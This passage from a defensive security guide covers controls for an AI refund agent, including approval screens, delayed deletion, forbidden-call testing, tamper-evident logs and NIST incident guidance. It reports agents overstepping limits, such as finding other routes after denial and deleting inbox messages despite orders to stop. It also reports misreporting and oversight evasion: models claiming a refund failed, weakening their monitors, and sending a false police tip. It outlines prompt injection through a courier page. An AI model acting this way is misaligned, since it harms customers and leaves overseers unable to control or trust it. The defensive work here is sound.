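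A coding agent can't work this way, because its job is to write and run programs that nobody has planned. It needs a shell, and the practical choice is to run that shell in a sandbox without production credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Leaving one general tool beside the narrow ones is risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission.

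### Is the kettle really broken?

Even if the shop limits the refund amount and the agent's tools, it can still refund a customer for a kettle that works. No rule can determine whether the kettle works, because the order record shows what the customer bought but not what condition it arrived in.

Sometimes the shop can create a record of the missing fact. It could ask the customer to return the kettle, have the warehouse log its condition, and have the program check the log before paying. But shipping and inspecting a $40 kettle may cost more than the occasional false claim.

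Otherwise, a person can decide, but this helps only if they know or can find out something the program doesn't know. An employee can look at a photo of the damage or recognise a customer who reports a broken kettle every month. Someone who sees only the order number and an "approve" button can't decide any better than the program can.

The shop also has to enforce the approval step outside the model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. In *Concordat*, the model can request approval, but only a function in the application can grant it.

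### What the approver needs to see

Surapani and colleagues argue that an approver who sees only "Allow this action?" can't tell what authority they are lending to the agent. Following their list of what a prompt should contain, the shop's approval screen for the kettle might show:

- the order number, amount and destination, copied from the tool call
- the customer's own message and any photo
- the order record and the customer's earlier refunds
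- any outside pages the agent read before it proposed the refund
- options to approve this refund once, change the amount or refuse.

Ordinary code should fill in the approval screen from the tool call and the shop's records, because a summary from the agent can be wrong. If text on the courier's page leads the model to treat a parcel as crushed in transit, the model will probably write "damage confirmed by courier", and a busy employee will approve the refund. A summary can still save time if the approver can compare it with the original evidence.

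People approving a call need to know what it will do, and seeing the exact call doesn't always tell them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

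### How often people catch a bad action

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work.

Anthropic also tested this more directly by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

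An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that classifier the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The drop over a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which some practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or under time pressure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

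Yan found a much higher catch rate among people outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions, and each prompt described the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group refused about 60% of those seven.

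| Unrequested action | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

The clearer prompts may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Another likely reason is that Yan's participants met an unrequested action in more than a third of prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a long series of safe ones. Staff who approve refunds would usually be closer to the testers' situation.

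Yan found no sign that people pay more attention when they are asked less often. A second group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. The study was small, it used no real money or data, and this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. The result is a reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless.

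Suppose staff review all 500 of the shop's $100 refunds and every complaint is false. The shop loses $43,200 if they catch 13.6% of the false complaints and $20,000 if they catch 60%. Staff who know the shop's customers might do better than either, but the $2,000 ceiling limits the loss even if they catch none.

### Railway's 48-hour window

When neither a rule nor a person stops a bad action, the shop may still be able to reverse it. Railway already had a system for this when PocketOS lost its database in April 2026. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how it works:

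1. Someone asks to delete a volume. Railway marks it with a deletion time 48 hours away and leaves the data in place.
2. Railway emails the project's administrators.
3. If somebody cancels within the 48 hours, Railway removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, Railway destroys the data.

The system covered deletions through the dashboard but not through the API. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a database to an API deletion and asked Railway to recover it. An employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, that such a deletion was immediate and permanent.

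Railway's 48-hour delay now covers deletions made through the API. If it had done so then, PocketOS could probably have cancelled the deletion, because it knew about the loss by the next morning. Its customers might still have arrived to find no bookings, since Railway freezes a volume during the delay. In another forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user found that the volume's files couldn't be accessed until somebody restored it.

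An agent must also not be able to skip the delay. In a function that Abdelwahab published, Railway deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if details such as the user's identity are missing. Delaying deletion whenever any of this information is missing, and requiring a separate permission for immediate deletion, would be safer.

### Staged changes and separate backups

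Railway also lets users stage changes to a project. It shows how the proposed changes differ from the current settings, so an approver can see if a routine update would also remove a database. Nothing is applied until somebody deploys the changes. If they would destroy something, the person deploying them must be an administrator and must pass two-factor authentication if they have set it up. Staging offers little protection if the agent has permission to deploy its own changes.

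Backups protect against mistakes that nobody notices in time. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies that Railway keeps for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If an agent corrupts some orders and nobody notices for ten days, the daily copies from before the mistake are gone, so the owner has to use a weekly one. Restoring any copy also loses whatever customers did after Railway made it.

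The backups need to be out of the agent's reach. Abdelwahab says that Railway began delaying the deletion of backups too after the PocketOS case. The safest arrangement is to keep a copy under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't use.

### What the shop can't take back

Disclosure is the clearest case of permanent harm. The shop can replace a leaked payment key, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. On the ten-point scale that Anthropic uses to grade harmful actions, leaking a company's entire source code scores 10, while deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

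Most outgoing payments are nearly as hard to reverse. Once a refund reaches a customer's account, the shop usually has to ask for the money back, and a dishonest customer will refuse. Cryptocurrency payments are even harder to reverse because no bank can cancel them.

A delay before sending can help with both. If the shop holds refunds until the next morning, staff have a chance to notice 500 broken products before any money leaves, but honest customers wait an extra day. The shop could also hold outgoing emails for a few minutes, but that would help only if somebody reviewed them.

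These are the controls that would suit some common actions, including a few that the refund agent shouldn't be able to take at all:

| Action | Possible loss | Can the owner reverse it? | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to an order | Small | Yes | Keep a log of changes |
| Refund $40 on the customer's own order | Small, but it adds up | Rarely, once sent | Check each call, set a daily ceiling, hold before sending |
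| Refund more than the $100 limit | Moderate | Rarely, once sent | Require approval based on the original evidence |
| Email a customer about their order | Usually small | No | Fix the recipient and limit what the agent can include |
| Export the customer list | Very large | No | Don't give the agent this operation |
| Change the payout account | Very large | Only before the next payout | Let only a person do it, notify the owner and delay the change |
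| Delete a test database | Small | Yes, with a delay or backup | Limit the credential to the test environment |
| Delete the live database | Very large | Only with a delay or separate backup | Stage the change, require an administrator, delay the deletion |
| Run any shell command | Depends on what it can reach | Depends on the command | Use a sandbox without production credentials |

Surapani and colleagues would be stricter about refunds. They recommend fresh approval for every high-consequence action, including all payments. That makes sense for a company that pays a few large invoices a week. But at a shop that pays dozens of $40 refunds a day, staff would probably get used to clicking "approve" and be less likely to stop the one refund that deserves a closer look.

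## Testing the controls and detecting misuse

The shop now has a broker that holds its payment key, a program that checks each refund, and a $2,000 daily ceiling. Before customers use the agent, somebody should try to get forbidden refunds past these controls.

The tester needs a dummy key and a simulated payment service that records refunds without moving money, and should confirm that nothing in the test can reach a real system. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines in some of Anthropic's 2026 tests connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Outside organisations were among the victims.

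### A test in six steps

1. List every path to the payment service, including sub-agents, old scripts with their own keys and browsers with saved logins. For each credential, Kenney and colleagues recommend recording the owner, scope, expiry date and how to replace it.
2. Make a legitimate refund of $40 on order 1042. If this fails, the forbidden refunds will probably fail too, and their failure will prove nothing about the check.
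3. Try to read the key. Search the agent's files, settings, logs, error messages and conversation for it.
4. Submit forbidden calls directly. A short script takes the model's place and requests $400 on order 1043, a second refund on order 1042 and a new payout account.
5. Try to get around the check. Send the same forbidden calls along every path on the list, send two refunds at the same moment, and switch off the checking program to confirm that refunds stop.
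6. Run past refunds through the check and count how many legitimate ones it refuses.

The tester should write down the expected result of each attempt in advance. They should then read the actual result from the simulated payment service's records, because a model can report that a refund failed when it went through.

A dummy key makes the search in step 3 easier because the tester who created it can search for its exact text and for common encodings of it. Kenney and colleagues instead looked for text that resembled common types of key, which they note can miss unfamiliar formats.

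The forbidden calls should cover every part of the shop's rule, with values on both sides of each limit. For the $100 limit, these values would be $100 and $100.01, as well as −$40 and NaN. If the shop's broker issues tokens, the tests can also include the attacks Dantuluri and Sundi tried on their own broker: removing a restriction from a token, using an expired token, passing on a token the agent didn't hold, and using a token derived from one the broker had already revoked.

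The shop needs both the search for the key and the forbidden calls because OWASP lists leaking a credential and misusing a tool as separate risks for agents.

For the last step, suppose the tester replays 300 refunds that staff approved last month, and the check blocks nine. At that 3% rate, a shop that pays 30 refunds a day would turn away about one honest customer a day. The nine may share a feature, such as a replaced card, that the shop can account for in its rule.

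### Why the tester should leave the model out

It might seem more realistic to send the agent hostile messages and see whether any money moves. But an injected refund gets through only if the model proposes it and the check then allows it:

P(forbidden refund) = P(model proposes it) × P(check allows it, given that the model proposes it).

Suppose the tester sends 100 hostile messages and the model ignores 95 of them. The other five lead to forbidden calls, and the check refuses all five. No money moved in 100 attempts, but the check handled only five calls. If the shop later switches to a cheaper model that proposes 60 forbidden calls, it can infer very little from the earlier result about how many the check will stop.

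Submitting all 100 forbidden calls directly from a script tests the check 100 times. The result also remains useful when the shop changes its model, because the check treats identical calls the same way, whichever model proposed them.

Submitting the calls directly also fits Dantuluri and Sundi's standard. They consider a system well governed only if an agent that an attacker fully controls still can't exceed the authority it was explicitly given.

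The direct test can't show how often the model will propose a forbidden call, or find a bad refund that the rule permits, such as $40 for a customer who only asked about the warranty. The shop still needs to test the agent with realistic conversations to find those problems.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the check wrongly allows a fraction *p* of forbidden calls. If each call is an independent trial, the chance that the check refuses all *n* calls in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

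(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With only the five forbidden calls that the model proposed in the example above, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Sending all 100 forbidden calls directly would lower that upper bound to 3%. The Corvic test had 16 probes, while the ScopeGate trials included 48 fixed forbidden calls and 29 from an adaptive attacker.

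These bounds are too optimistic for most security tests. The formula assumes that the tester draws calls at random from those the check will receive in use, and that the results are independent. Neither assumption holds when someone picks the attacks by hand. If 48 calls each name a different unauthorised account, the same line of code may reject them all, so the 48 results are closer to one independent result. Repeating a call doesn't help, because a program with fixed rules will usually return the same result each time. Kenney and colleagues therefore say that no confidence interval is meaningful for their 16 probes.

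The bound is even weaker against an attacker who adapts. Suppose the check makes a mistake on only one in 10,000 possible calls, perhaps because of an unusual number format. A random test would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds the mistake can use that call every time, raising their success rate from 0.01% to 100%.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected 200,000 forged tokens, which would give an upper bound of 0.0015% on the rate at which it accepts forgeries. However, it still accepted a stolen token presented with the victim's identity. A tester learns more from a few calls that test each condition in the rule than from thousands that test the same condition.

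The formula suits the replay of past refunds better. If the check refused none of 300 randomly chosen past refunds, the shop could reasonably expect it to refuse at most about 1% of legitimate refunds, as long as future customers resemble past ones.

### Why misuse looks normal in the logs

The payment service might log a refund like this: "refund, order 1042, $40, payment key accepted, completed." The key is valid, the request comes from the shop's own server, and every field has the right format, so an alarm for failed logins, unknown computers or malformed requests would not go off.

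The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's security guidance, held a workshop in May 2026. Participants also found that conventional monitoring of networks, computers and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Shared credentials make misuse harder to trace. If staff, scripts and the agent all use one payment key, the log can't show which of them made a refund. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates the agent.

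The shop can't rely on recreating the event later, either. The workshop's participants noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so replaying the conversation may not reproduce the bad refund. The shop has to record what happens at the time and keep the record long enough to investigate misuse that is discovered late. According to the TechRadar article, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. A shop that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the relevant ones by then.

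### What each record needs

A useful record shows who asked, which agent acted, which credential it used, what action it requested, with what arguments, what prompted the request, and what the check decided. Surapani and colleagues also want the record to include the chain of agents through which the authority passed, which matters if a sub-agent requested the refund.

Suppose somebody changed the shop's refund rule last week so that gift recipients can get help. The new version, version 12, no longer checks whether the person asking bought the item. Customer 311 then reports a broken kettle and gives order number 1042. The order table lists customer 207 as the buyer, and the order wasn't a gift.

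| Field | Full record | Same record without the requester |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Customer 311, from the login | Missing |
| Agent | Refund agent, session 5820 | Refund agent, session 5820 |
| Credential | "payments", version 7 | "payments", version 7 |
| Action | Create a refund | Create a refund |
| Arguments | Order 1042, $40, original card | Order 1042, $40, original card |
| What prompted it | Chat message reporting a broken kettle | Chat message reporting a broken kettle |
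| Decision | Allowed under rule version 12 | Allowed under rule version 12 |

With the full record, a simple program can compare the requester, customer 311, with the order's owner, customer 207, and flag the refund. Customer 311 may have mistyped the order number, but the shop has still refunded someone who didn't ask. Without the requester, the record describes an ordinary refund, with the right amount, the right card and a plausible complaint. An investigator could look for a name in the conversation, but anyone can type any name.

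Trusted software should fill in every field of a log entry, and the credential field should contain the key's name and version, never the key itself. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies and any secrets in web addresses before storing a log. They cite OWASP's separate list of MCP risks, which includes secrets left in protocol logs under its first risk.

### Current guidance on identity and logging

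NIST's recommendations have become more specific during 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project that would link agents' actions to their identities and to particular users, and track where prompts and other inputs came from. It also asked the public how agents could keep logs of their actions that nobody could secretly alter.

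NIST published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for an agent identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched the agent, and for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. They also call for a record that the agent can't alter and that reveals tampering.

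One common way to reveal tampering is to chain the records together. If H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, the program computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

for each new record. Changing an old record changes every fingerprint after it. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the shop should regularly save the latest fingerprint somewhere that neither the agent nor the logging program can change.

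NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and it hasn't yet published its practice guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may also update its general guide to managing logs. Organizations can follow the principles now, but they can't yet buy a product that NIST has shown to satisfy them.

### Comparing two sets of records

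The shop should also compare its own records with the payment service's list of refunds every day. Every refund on the list should match one that the check allowed. If the payment service paid a refund that never went through the check, somebody bypassed it. The TechRadar article recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim, since agents have sometimes weakened the programs that monitor them. The writer's company sells security services, but the advice is sound and takes little effort to follow.

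A run of refused calls also deserves attention, because it may come from an attacker looking for a gap in the controls or from a rule that keeps blocking honest customers.

Another way to catch an agent that goes looking for credentials is to leave a decoy. The shop could put a key with no permissions in an old settings file that no program uses. Any attempt to use that key would mean that somebody, or some agent, had been searching where it shouldn't. NIST and two other US agencies suggest such decoys in guidance from October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

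### What to do after a bad refund

Suppose a member of staff finds customer 311's refund the next morning. The shop should:

1. Stop the agent's session, along with any sub-agents and refunds still waiting to go out, and save the conversation and logs.
2. Revoke the credential that the agent used, including any tokens derived from it, and confirm that the payment service now refuses it.
3. Find every refund made under rule version 12 in which the requester wasn't the buyer. Cancel those that haven't gone out and try to recover the rest.
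4. Correct the rule. It should allow a refund only if the requester bought the item or the order record names them as the recipient of a gift.

Stopping one program may not be enough, because an agent can have work running in several connected services. If the key never left the broker, step 2 only requires revoking the agent's permission to use it.

The October guidance recommends a similar response. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian summary, lists isolating the affected systems, revoking credentials, rebuilding what the agent compromised and measuring the damage. It also says organisations should find the root cause, not just fix the weakness the agent used.

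The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection from its definition of a control incident, because it treats the attacker as having instructed the agent. If a shop's agent followed instructions on a hostile web page, the incident would therefore fall outside the definition, but the steps above would still suit the shop.

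Replacing the key is the right remedy when a thief has copied it, because the copy stops working, but it would not stop customer 311, who never had the key. If the shop replaces *s* with a new key *s*′ that has the same permissions, then Act(*s*′) = Act(*s*). The broker will attach the new key to the agent's requests just as it attached the old one, and rule version 12 will still allow the refund. Customer 311 could give another stranger's order number a minute later and get the same result.

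Before restarting the agent, the shop should confirm that its logging, network limits and shutdown procedure work, as the October guidance recommends. It should also add customer 311's request to the list of forbidden calls and submit it directly. If the payment service records another refund, the shop hasn't fixed the rule.
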